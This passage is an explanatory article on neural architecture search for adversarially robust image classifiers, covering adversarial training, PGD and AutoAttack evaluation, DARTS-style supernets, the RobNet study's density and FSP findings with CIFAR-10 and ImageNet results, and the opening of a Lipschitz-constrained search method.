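# Neural architecture search for adversarial robustness

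## Adversarial training and how architecture search works

Neural architecture search uses an algorithm to choose a neural network's operations and the connections between them. Most of the field has used it to raise accuracy on ordinary data. Since 2019, some researchers have tried using it to find image classifiers that still work when somebody has tampered with the image. Their work combines adversarial training and architecture search, which developed separately, and takes nearly all its terms from them.

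### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that they could make a network misclassify images by adding a "hardly perceptible" change, which they found by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the images. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In the standard illustration, given in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

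A usable definition of an adversarial example must limit how much the image can change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. Another image z is an adversarial example if it is a valid image, lies within a distance ε of x, and the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than c. The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel value.

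CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, so random guessing scores 10%. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear unit to explain why such small changes to an image can fool a network. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the output rises by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel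 stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

### Adversarial training and the attacks

Standard training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its loss L small on unmodified images, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the output is for an image x with label y. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

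$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the change δ within the limit that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which reduces that loss averaged over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice the result depends mainly on how good an approximate attack the available compute allows.

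The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and then moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

One step in a straight line is a crude way to climb a curved surface. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size η and recomputes the gradient after each:

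$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the permitted region. A number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes 20 steps.

Adversarial training runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, and repeats with the next batch. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, so each update takes several times as much computation as in standard training. They justified the weight update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case point gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the adversarial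 loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

Mądry and colleagues found that, at this perturbation size, a network trained only against FGSM overfits to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and has no robustness against PGD.

Adversarially trained networks are evaluated on both clean and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its size. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same design reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with standard training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

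Robust accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where PGD failed. Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. The attack then has no direction to follow, however many adversarial examples lie nearby. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

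- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which does not suffer from the rounding problem, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which seeks the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, which changes the image at random and uses only the network's output scores, with no gradients.

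An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 defended networks (excluding defences that use randomness) and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One network had 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0.00% against the second.

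For plain adversarial training, reported robust accuracy was fairly close to what AutoAttack measured. A network from Mądry and colleagues with 87.14% clean accuracy had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, which fell to 44.04% under AutoAttack. A PGD-20 result for an adversarially trained network is therefore probably close to correct. It can still be off by two or three points, which makes it hard to compare architectures that differ by no more than that.

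These conventions are still in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, tests at 8/255 with FGSM, PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Scores, however, have changed a good deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack at 8/255. Their mean clean accuracy was 87.49% and their mean robust accuracy 53.44%. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. By comparison, the best network with standard training has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

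Most efforts to raise robust accuracy have changed the loss, the data or the attack used in training. But Mądry and colleagues pointed out that, once the permitted changes to the images are fixed, the lowest loss attainable in the min-max problem depends entirely on the network's architecture. Some of their small networks learned to give every image the same label when trained against PGD, although standard training could make the same networks accurate classifiers. Some architectures are evidently unfit for adversarial training, and perhaps others are unusually well suited to it.

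### The parts of an architecture search

*HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of the field, divides every architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the algorithm can choose from. The search strategy is the rule for moving through that set, for instance by evolution, reinforcement learning or gradient descent. Performance estimation is the method of judging a candidate without training it fully.

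The last part determines whether a search is practical. Early searches trained many candidates separately, and Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) report in *DARTS* that two prominent ones took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day). A search for robustness needs even more computation, because evaluating candidates properly would mean training each one adversarially.

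Searches keep the space manageable by designing a small module, the cell, and stacking copies of it to make the whole network. A cell is a directed graph without loops. Its nodes are feature maps, the grids of intermediate values that a network computes from an image, and each edge carries an operation that transforms one feature map into a contribution to another. Node j adds up what arrives from all earlier nodes:

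$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}(x^{(i)})$$

Here o^(i,j) is the operation on the edge from node i to node j. The cell's two input nodes hold the outputs of the previous two cells, and the cell's output is the concatenation of its intermediate nodes.

The cell used by Liu and colleagues has four intermediate nodes, which gives 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 edges. Each edge can carry one of eight operations. Four are convolutions, which slide a small filter over the feature map, and two are pooling operations, which summarize small patches of it. The identity passes the feature map on unchanged, and "zero" means no connection. Fourteen edges with eight options each allow about 4.4 trillion combinations per cell. The network uses both normal cells and reduction cells, which shrink the feature map.

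### Supernets and shared weights

No one can train trillions of networks, or even a reasonably large sample of them. Researchers instead train a single network, called the supernet, in which every edge carries all the candidate operations at once. Each candidate architecture is a part of the supernet, obtained by switching off the operations it doesn't use.

The saving comes from sharing weights among candidates. For example, the supernet stores one set of filter weights for a 3×3 convolution on the edge from node 1 to node 3, and every candidate with that convolution on that edge uses the same set. This is why *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) also calls the supernet the "weight-sharing" or "one-shot" model. After training the supernet once, a researcher can score any candidate with the weights it inherits.

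The scores only approximate how candidates would perform if trained separately, because the shared weights are a compromise among all of them. The search needs these scores to rank the candidates as separate training would. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the RobNet architectures, relies on earlier evidence of a "near-monotonic" relation between a candidate's accuracy with inherited weights and its accuracy after separate training. This relation has been observed but not proven. If the supernet ranks candidates badly, the search will return a poor architecture without any sign that something went wrong.

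### Differentiable search

A supernet makes each candidate cheap to score, but the algorithm still has to choose which ones to score. Architectures are discrete things, and there is no gradient pointing from a convolution towards a pooling operation. DARTS, the method of Liu and colleagues, removes this obstacle by letting every edge carry a blend of all its operations, with adjustable proportions. If O is the set of operations, the edge from i to j computes

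$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o^{(i,j)})}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)})}\, o(x)$$

The numbers α are the architecture parameters, one for each operation on each edge. The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. If an edge has three options, with α = 2 for a convolution, 1 for the identity and 0 for pooling, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A small change in α shifts the shares slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the architecture the same way it adjusts weights.

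There are two sets of numbers to learn, and DARTS fits them to different data. The weights w minimize the loss on the training set. The architecture parameters minimize the loss on a separate validation set, given the best weights for that architecture:

$$\min_\alpha \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

Solving this exactly would require training the supernet to completion before every small change to α. Liu and colleagues instead alternate between updating α once and updating w once. When they update α, they approximate the ideal weights w*(α) by taking one training step of size ξ from the current weights. Setting ξ to zero skips this step and speeds up the search, but it led to worse architectures in their experiments.

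A toy problem from the same paper shows why the look-ahead helps. It has one weight w and one architecture parameter α. The training loss is (w − α)², so the best weight is always w = α. The validation loss is αw − 2α + 1, which becomes (α − 1)² when w = α, so the best value of α is 1. If the search ignores how w responds to α, the gradient for α is w − 2, and the search settles at α = w = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of the optimal 0. With a look-ahead of ξ = 0.5, it settles at exactly α = w = 1. A real supernet has no such value of ξ that gives the exact answer, and Liu and colleagues knew of no guarantee that their procedure converges.

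When the search ends, the blend has to become an ordinary network. The basic rule, which *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) also gives, is to keep the operation with the largest share on each edge and delete the rest. DARTS also limits each node to its two strongest incoming connections, which must come from different earlier nodes, and neither can use the "zero" operation. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times from different random starting points and chose the best of the four cells after a short training run. They then built a larger network from that cell and trained it from scratch. The search itself took a few GPU days.

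Deleting the weaker operations changes the network more than it appears to. In the example with three options, the final network loses a third of the blend on that edge, and every other edge undergoes a similar loss at the same time. Gambella and colleagues describe the resulting "discretization gap", in which the supernet's validation performance can be a poor predictor of the final architecture's. This often happens because the search has relied too heavily on skip connections, the edges that pass a feature map on unchanged.

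The same search methods can target robustness as well as clean accuracy. Researchers can compute the losses on adversarial examples, or add a penalty for some property that seems to make networks fragile, without changing the rest of the method.

### Hand-designed networks and the question of fair comparison

Searched architectures compete with a few hand-designed families. ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, giving the signal a shortcut past those layers. WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels in each layer. The numbers in its name are its depth and widening factor, so WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic version. DenseNet feeds the output of each layer to all the later layers in the same block. The search space of Guo and colleagues includes both ResNet and DenseNet wiring, so a search of that space could in principle rediscover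 either.

These networks vary greatly in size. Gambella and colleagues count 36.48 million parameters in WideResNet-28-10 and 11.17 million in ResNet-18. Mądry and colleagues got their 45.8% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet widened tenfold.

A network's robustness depends on its weights as well as its architecture. *NERO-Net* (2026) argues that much of the work on robust architectures relies on adversarial training, which makes the architecture's own contribution hard to isolate. This objection is strong when the networks being compared were trained differently, but weaker when they were all trained the same way. In *AdvRush*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2021) gave ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and several searched architectures identical adversarial training before attacking them. Any consistent difference in robustness must then come from the architecture, or at least from how well it responds to that particular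 training, and the distinction hardly matters to someone choosing a network to train adversarially.

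## Sampling from an adversarially trained supernet: RobNet

If some wirings suit adversarial training better than others, one way to find them is to adversarially train many networks and see what the robust ones have in common. Guo and colleagues did roughly this in 2019. They sampled a thousand networks from one supernet, because training each separately would have taken far too much compute. Most searches use a supernet to find the single best network and discard the other candidates. Guo's team wanted the poor candidates as well, because they had to compare good networks with bad ones to find a pattern.

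Guo and colleagues argued that a network's wiring affects its robustness. They compared networks built from the same few operations, giving them all the same adversarial training and testing them against the same attack. They reported that robust accuracy still differed and that the wiring alone predicted the differences. Their case is stronger because they reported using this pattern to find networks, which they called RobNets, that beat well-known hand-designed ones, even on datasets that played no part in the search.

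### The search space

The RobNet cell has the same skeleton as the DARTS cell, with two input nodes, four intermediate nodes and 14 edges, but a much shorter list of operations. Guo and colleagues kept only a 3×3 separable convolution, the identity and "zero", mainly to make the computation for adversarial training manageable. A separable convolution filters each channel of the feature map on its own and then mixes the channels, which takes far fewer weights than doing both at once.

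They also dropped two restrictions. In a finished DARTS cell, each edge carries one operation and each node keeps two incoming connections. In a RobNet cell, an edge can carry a convolution and the identity at the same time, and a node can take input from every earlier node. The edge from node i to node j computes

$$o^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k^{(i,j)}\, o_k(x), \qquad \alpha_k^{(i,j)} \in \{0,1\}$$

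The architecture parameters α are binary in RobNet, whereas in DARTS they are continuous. Each edge has one parameter for the convolution and one for the identity, and "zero" means that both are off. The 14 edges therefore have 28 parameters, which allow 2²⁸ − 1 cells, or about 270 million, excluding the empty one.

This space is far smaller than the DARTS space of 4.4 trillion cells, but it includes cells with much denser wiring. An edge with both switches on works like a ResNet block, and connecting each node to all earlier nodes gives something close to DenseNet.

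### Training the supernet and sampling from it

In their survey, Gambella and colleagues separate RobNet from the robust searches that extend DARTS. RobNet has no gradient descent on the architecture at all. The supernet starts with every switch on, and each training step then goes as follows:

1. Switch off a random selection of operations, which leaves one sub-network.
2. Attack that sub-network with PGD-7, using steps of 2/255, to turn a batch of training images into adversarial examples.
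3. Update the sub-network's weights to lower its loss on those examples.
4. Switch everything back on and take the next batch.

Other candidates share the updated weights, so each step trains many architectures a little. Because the attack targets a different sub-network each time, the supernet trains on adversarial examples made against many architectures and can't specialize in resisting attacks on just one.

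The random switching-off, called path dropout, comes from *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search* by Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018). Without it, operations come to depend on one another, and removing even an unimportant one can ruin the predictions. When Bender and colleagues dropped few paths, most candidates scored very badly and the top scorers were not always the best networks. When they dropped most of the paths, the supernet no longer concentrated on the most useful operations, and all the scores fell between 66% and 78%.

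The assumption that a supernet ranks candidates correctly comes from the same work. Bender and colleagues scored about 20,000 architectures with inherited weights, took a few from each level of accuracy, and trained those separately for about 28 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The two sets of accuracies were almost perfectly correlated, but the differences were much larger with inherited weights. Those accuracies ranged from 30% to 90%, while the separately trained networks all reached between 92.0% and 94.5%.

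All of that was standard training. Guo and colleagues applied the assumption to adversarial training without testing it. Some indirect evidence comes from Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020), who reused the RobNet cell design in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*. They scored 200 random architectures with supernets trained in different ways and compared the rankings. The rankings from a supernet trained against FGSM and one trained against PGD-7 had a correlation of only 0.085, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they trained against PGD-7 and used the faster FGSM only for scoring, the correlation was 0.97. So step 2 probably does need the slower PGD-7 attack. The comparison doesn't show whether the PGD-7 ranking matches the one that adversarially training each architecture separately would give.

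After training the supernet, Guo and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 architectures that inherited the supernet's weights. They then fine-tuned each one separately with three epochs of adversarial training. This raised robust accuracy a great deal, even though they later used 200 epochs for full training. They attributed the gain to the fact that shared weights are a compromise between architectures.

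A later experiment shows how large this compromise can be. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) trained a supernet on CIFAR-10 by sampling a random sub-network at each step, then tested 2,000 sub-networks without fine-tuning. Even the most accurate scored about 13 points below a separately trained ResNet-50. Their supernet covered more than 10¹⁹ networks of different depths and widths, a harder case than RobNet's single cell design. Still, scores from inherited weights alone would have been an unreliable basis for conclusions about wiring.

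### Dense cells were more robust

Guo and colleagues attacked the 1,000 fine-tuned networks with PGD on validation images. This was a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. The mean robust accuracy was 50.3%. Most networks were close to that, but a long tail did worse, and the published histogram runs from about 42% to 52%. (They do not give the number of PGD steps, so the figure isn't comparable with their later test results.)

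To find out what distinguished the most robust networks from the least robust, they sorted the networks by robust accuracy, labelled the top 300 "robust" and the bottom 300 "non-robust", and left out the 400 in between. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the 28 switches. Such a classifier gives each switch a weight, adds up the weights of the switches that are on, and compares the total with a threshold, so it cannot capture effects that depend on particular combinations of connections. It still labelled 98.7% of the 600 networks correctly.

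That result is striking, even though accuracy was measured on the same networks the classifier was trained on. A linear classifier with only 28 weights can't come close to fitting 600 arbitrary labels, so the relation between switches and robustness in this sample is real. Leaving out the middle 400 networks did make the task easier, since networks near the boundary are the hardest to label.

Almost all of the 28 weights were positive. In other words, switching on nearly any operation, on nearly any edge, moved a network towards the robust group. This led Guo and colleagues to define a cell's density as the share of its possible operations that are switched on:

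$$D = \frac{|E_{\text{connected}}|}{|E|} = \frac{\sum_{i,j,k} \alpha_k^{(i,j)}}{|E|}$$

In this formula, |E| is the number of possible operations across all edges, which is 28. A cell with ten convolutions and eleven identity operations switched on has a density of 21/28 = 0.75.

The first of their three findings is that densely connected cells are more robust. They report a strong correlation between density and robust accuracy but give no coefficient. Their plot covers densities of roughly 0.65 to 0.79 and robust accuracies of 45% to 52%, so about four more switches turned on out of 28 are associated with several more points of robust accuracy. Flipping a fair coin for each switch would give an average density of 0.5. The sample therefore seems to have leaned towards dense cells, and the finding may provide little evidence about sparse ones.

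Guo and colleagues only suggest that density helps because densely connected patterns learn to resist adversarial features during adversarial training. The benefit may instead come from the network's larger size, since each extra convolution adds parameters.

The other possibility is that the supernet favours dense cells. Bender and colleagues found that a candidate scores better the closer its predictions are to those of the nearly complete supernet, and dense candidates keep more of the supernet. Ning and colleagues also argue that searches with a single supernet favour larger wirings. Fine-tuning should reduce any such advantage, but three epochs may not remove it. But Bender and colleagues also looked for the smallest architectures that still scored in about the top tenth, and after separate training these did nearly as well as the overall top scorers, so the scores from their supernet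 did not just reflect size.

### Convolutions on direct edges

Guo and colleagues next asked where to put the parameters if the total is limited. Nearly all the parameters in a cell belong to its convolutions, so they measured its size by the number of convolutions. They distinguished direct edges, which connect a node to the next one (j = i + 1), from skip edges, which jump over at least one node (j > i + 1). If the two inputs count as nodes 1 and 2, a cell has four direct edges and ten skip edges.

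In the sample of 1,000, robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of convolutions, and convolutions on direct edges contributed more than those on skip edges. To examine this difference at roughly constant size, the RobNet study set three budgets: fewer than 7 convolutions, 8 to 10, and more than 11. It sampled 100 architectures for each budget and calculated the share of each cell's convolutions that lay on direct edges.

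For the small and medium budgets, networks with a larger share of their convolutions on direct edges tended to have higher robust accuracy. There was no clear relation for the large budget, and Guo and colleagues speculate that dense wiring matters most at that size. Their second finding, that convolutions should go on direct edges first, is therefore limited to cases where parameters are scarce.

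The RobNet paper gives no mechanism, but depth is a plausible one. Four convolutions on the four direct edges form a chain, so a signal can pass through all of them in turn. If the four convolutions are instead on the edges from the first input to each of the four nodes, they run in parallel, and the signal passes through only one. Both arrangements have the same number of parameters, but the chain makes the network deeper.

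This comparison is stronger evidence that wiring matters than the density result is, because it at least partly controls for size. But the same plot shows clear boundaries between the accuracies at the three budgets. In this search space, moving to a larger budget had a more obvious effect than rearranging the convolutions within one.

### Letting every cell differ

Until now, all cells in a network had the same wiring. Guo and colleagues next let each cell have its own, which they call the cell-free setting. With L cells, the number of possible networks grows to about (10⁸)^L. For a network of only eight cells, Ning and colleagues give a figure of 2.7 × 10⁶⁷. A random sample covers only a tiny fraction of that space, and fine-tuning every sampled network takes a lot of computation, so Guo and colleagues wanted a quick way to reject bad candidates.

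They took their inspiration from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's output for an image and its output for the attacked version. They applied the idea inside the network, to the way each cell transforms its input. For this they used the flow-of-solution-procedure (FSP) matrix, which Yim, Joo and colleagues (2017), in *A Gift From Knowledge Distillation*, had introduced to train one network to imitate another's processing from layer to layer. For cell l, the matrix is

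$$G_l(x;\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{h}\sum_{t=1}^{w} \frac{F^{\text{in}}_{l,s,t}(x;\theta) \times F^{\text{out}}_{l,s,t}(x;\theta)}{h \times w}$$

F^in and F^out are the feature maps that enter and leave the cell, h and w are their height and width, and s and t are the coordinates of a position. The matrix has one entry for each pair of an input channel and an output channel. Each entry is the product of the two channels' values, averaged over all positions. A large entry means the two channels tend to be active in the same places.

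The next step is to compare the matrix for a clean image x with the matrix for its adversarial version x′, averaged over N images:

$$L_l^{\text{FSP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \left\| G_l(x;\theta) - G_l(x';\theta) \right\|_2^2$$

In a toy cell with one input channel, one output channel and two positions, the FSP matrix has a single entry. On the clean image, the input values are 1 and 2 and the output values are 3 and 1, so the entry is (1×3 + 2×1)/2 = 2.5. If the attack swaps the output values but leaves the input unchanged, the entry becomes (1×1 + 2×3)/2 = 3.5, and the squared FSP distance is 1. The distance is nonzero because the output values have changed position relative to the input, even though the values themselves are the same.

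To see whether the distance was informative, Guo and colleagues sampled 50 cell-free architectures without fine-tuning them. For each one, they measured the FSP distance in every cell and the network's gap between clean and robust accuracy. In the deeper cells, a larger distance went with a larger gap. Their conference poster plots this data for cells 2, 10, 15 and 17, with gaps of up to 40 points. From these results they drew their third finding, that robust networks have a low FSP distance in their deeper cells.

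A small gap between clean and robust accuracy does not guarantee high robust accuracy. A network that gives every image the same label has a gap of zero, but both accuracies are low. The FSP distance would therefore be a poor way to choose a final network. It makes more sense as a filter before a proper test of robust accuracy, which is how Guo and colleagues used it. Computing it requires adversarial examples for every candidate, but no training.

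### Choosing the RobNets

Guo and colleagues used the three findings to select networks for a full comparison. For the networks with identical cells, they rejected every cell with a density below 0.5 and then kept those in which the "portion of direct convolutions" was above 0.5. From what remained they sampled 50 architectures for each of the three budgets, fine-tuned them for three epochs and took the most robust in each group. These became RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large. (On four direct edges, a cell with more than 11 convolutions can't have over half of them there. The portion in this rule is presumably the share of direct edges that carry a convolution.)

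For the cell-free network, they sampled 300 architectures and averaged each one's FSP distance over its last ten cells. They rejected those with an average above 0.006 and fine-tuned the remaining 68 for three epochs. The one with the highest robust accuracy became RobNet-free.

They call the RobNets "representative" rather than the best, because the space is too large to find the best architecture. Each RobNet was the best of its own group of 50 or 68, though, so it is better than a typical member of that group. The procedure is in effect random search preceded by a filter, and 50 cells out of some 10⁸ is a tiny sample, so much better ones could exist.

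### Results on CIFAR-10

Guo and colleagues gave every network the same 200 epochs of PGD-7 adversarial training and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. "Size" is the number of parameters in millions.

| Network | Size | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 78.38% | 49.81% | 45.60% | 45.10% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.52 | 79.15% | 51.46% | 45.84% | 45.35% |
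| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.48 | 86.43% | 53.57% | 47.10% | 46.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 | 82.72% | 54.14% | 47.93% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-small | 4.41 | 78.05% | 53.93% | 48.32% | 48.07% |
| RobNet-medium | 5.66 | 78.33% | 54.55% | 49.13% | 48.96% |
| RobNet-large | 6.89 | 78.57% | 54.98% | 49.44% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.42 | 85.69% | 57.18% | 50.53% | 50.26% |
| RobNet-free | 5.49 | 82.79% | 58.38% | 52.74% | 52.57% |

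Under PGD-100, every RobNet beats every hand-designed network. RobNet-free leads DenseNet-121, the best hand-designed network, by 5.1 points with fewer parameters and the same clean accuracy. It leads WideResNet-28-10 by 5.7 points with less than a sixth of the parameters, although its clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower. Guo and colleagues tested three other hand-designed networks, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNeXt-29, and none scored above 46.04% under PGD-100.

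RobNet-large-v2 gives the fairest comparison with WideResNet-28-10 because the two are similar in size. It uses the same cell as RobNet-large, with more channels and more cells. Its clean accuracy is within a point of WideResNet-28-10's, and it is 3.4 points more robust, a difference that parameter count can't explain.

RobNet-large-v2 has nearly five times as many parameters as RobNet-large. Its clean accuracy is 7.1 points higher, but its robust accuracy is only 1.0 point higher. RobNet-free is smaller and more robust than both, which would be very hard to explain if only the number of parameters mattered.

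It is less clear why RobNet-free did better. Guo and colleagues credit the FSP-guided search, but RobNet-free differs from the other RobNets both in going through the FSP filter and in letting each cell have different wiring. They did not compare it with the best of 68 cell-free networks chosen without the filter, so the extra freedom might account for the whole gain.

DenseNet's 0.56-point lead over WideResNet under PGD-100, which they read as further support for dense wiring, could easily be chance. Each network has only one reported result, and when Ning and colleagues trained their own searched networks four times each, the standard deviation under PGD-100 was between 0.3 and 0.7 points. The 0.28-point difference between RobNet-medium and RobNet-large could also be chance, but RobNet-free's lead is much too large to be.

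Parameter counts also make the RobNets look somewhat more efficient than they are, because separable convolutions use few parameters for the amount of computation they do. RobNet-free has half the parameters of ResNet-18, but Ning and colleagues count 1,560 million arithmetic operations per image for RobNet-free and 1,110 million for ResNet-18. The quality of the baselines is a bigger concern, because the ResNet-18 that Ning and colleagues trained reached 51.5% under PGD-100, while Guo's team got 45.10%.

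Guo and colleagues ran PGD with up to 1,000 steps to check that the results did not depend on a weak attack. RobNet-large stayed about 2 points ahead of the hand-designed networks, and RobNet-free about 5. The attack hardly improved between 500 and 1,000 steps. They did not use AutoAttack, which appeared only in 2020, and running PGD for more steps can't fully replace testing with a different attack.

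They also tried black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the network's weights. They trained a second copy of each network, generated PGD-100 examples against the copy and used these on the original. RobNet-free classified 63.17% of them correctly, compared with 59.34% for DenseNet-121 and 55.68% for WideResNet-28-10. The test also helps to rule out a common kind of false robustness, in which a network resists direct attacks only because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Examples borrowed from another network then tend to work better than a direct attack. RobNet-free showed no sign of this, since the direct attack was more effective and reduced its accuracy to 52.57%. Examples made against other architectures worked no better than those from its own copy.

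Finally, they combined RobNet-large with feature denoising, which adds blocks that clean up a network's feature maps. This raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points, about as much as it did for ResNet-18. It also raised RobNet-large's clean accuracy from 78.57% to 84.03%, but barely changed ResNet-18's.

### Results on other datasets

Guo and colleagues searched only on CIFAR-10. They then adversarially trained the same architectures from scratch on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), and Tiny-ImageNet (small images in 200 classes). The figures are robust accuracies under PGD-100 at 8/255.

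| Dataset | RobNet-free | RobNet-large | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 55.59% | 51.26% | 47.23% | 46.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.87% | 23.19% | 22.38% | 22.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.87% | 19.90% | 19.12% | 16.96% |

The order is the same on all three datasets, which is good evidence that the search result is not specific to CIFAR-10. However, RobNet-free's lead over ResNet-50 varies a lot, from 8.4 points on SVHN to 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The comparison also leaves out DenseNet-121, the strongest hand-designed network on CIFAR-10.

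ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, is a much more demanding test. Ordinary adversarial training on it can occupy hundreds of GPUs for days. Guo and colleagues therefore used "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times and uses every gradient calculation to update both the attack and the weights. They repeated each batch four times, halved the size of the attack to 4/255, and tested only a 12.76-million-parameter version of RobNet-large.

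| Network | Size | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.52 | 60.20% | 32.76% | 31.81% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.52 | 63.34% | 35.38% | 34.32% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.16 | 64.44% | 36.99% | 35.99% |
| RobNet-large | 12.76 | 61.26% | 37.16% | 37.14% |

On ImageNet, RobNet-large is 5.3 points more accurate than ResNet-50 under PGD-100, with similar clean accuracy and just over half the parameters. Its lead over ResNet-152, the largest ResNet, is only 0.17 points under PGD-10 and 1.15 points under PGD-100, and ResNet-152's clean accuracy is 3.2 points higher. RobNet-large therefore does not clearly beat ResNet-152 overall, but it reaches about the same robust accuracy with less than a quarter of the parameters.

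## Searching for architectures with a small Lipschitz constant

Guo and colleagues sampled many networks and then looked for what the robust ones had in common. Other researchers have started from theory, picking a property that should make a network robust, writing it as a formula, and having the search optimize it together with accuracy. The natural choice is a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly.

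The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a network's constant is 2, an attacker who changes an image by 0.1 can't change the output by more than 0.2. Most of this work measures distance with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

Some evidence suggests that the Lipschitz constant matters when training controls it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple networks with about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose Lipschitz constants have upper bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more gradually as the ℓ2 attack grew. But that difference came from how the two networks learned their weights, and a search has to get a similar effect from the architecture.

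Dong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, tried this with a differentiable search called RACL. (Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) later published a journal version. The equations and results below are from 2020.)

### Deriving the bound

Let F(x) be the network's loss on an image x, and λ_F the Lipschitz constant of F. By definition, an attack δ can change the loss by only so much:

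$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \le \lambda_F \,\|\delta\|$$

If the attacker's change has size at most ε, the average adversarial loss is at most the average clean loss plus λ_F ε, where λ_F is the Lipschitz constant. A network with a low clean loss and a small λ_F therefore has a low adversarial loss. So RACL minimizes the clean loss while keeping λ_F at or below a target λ*.

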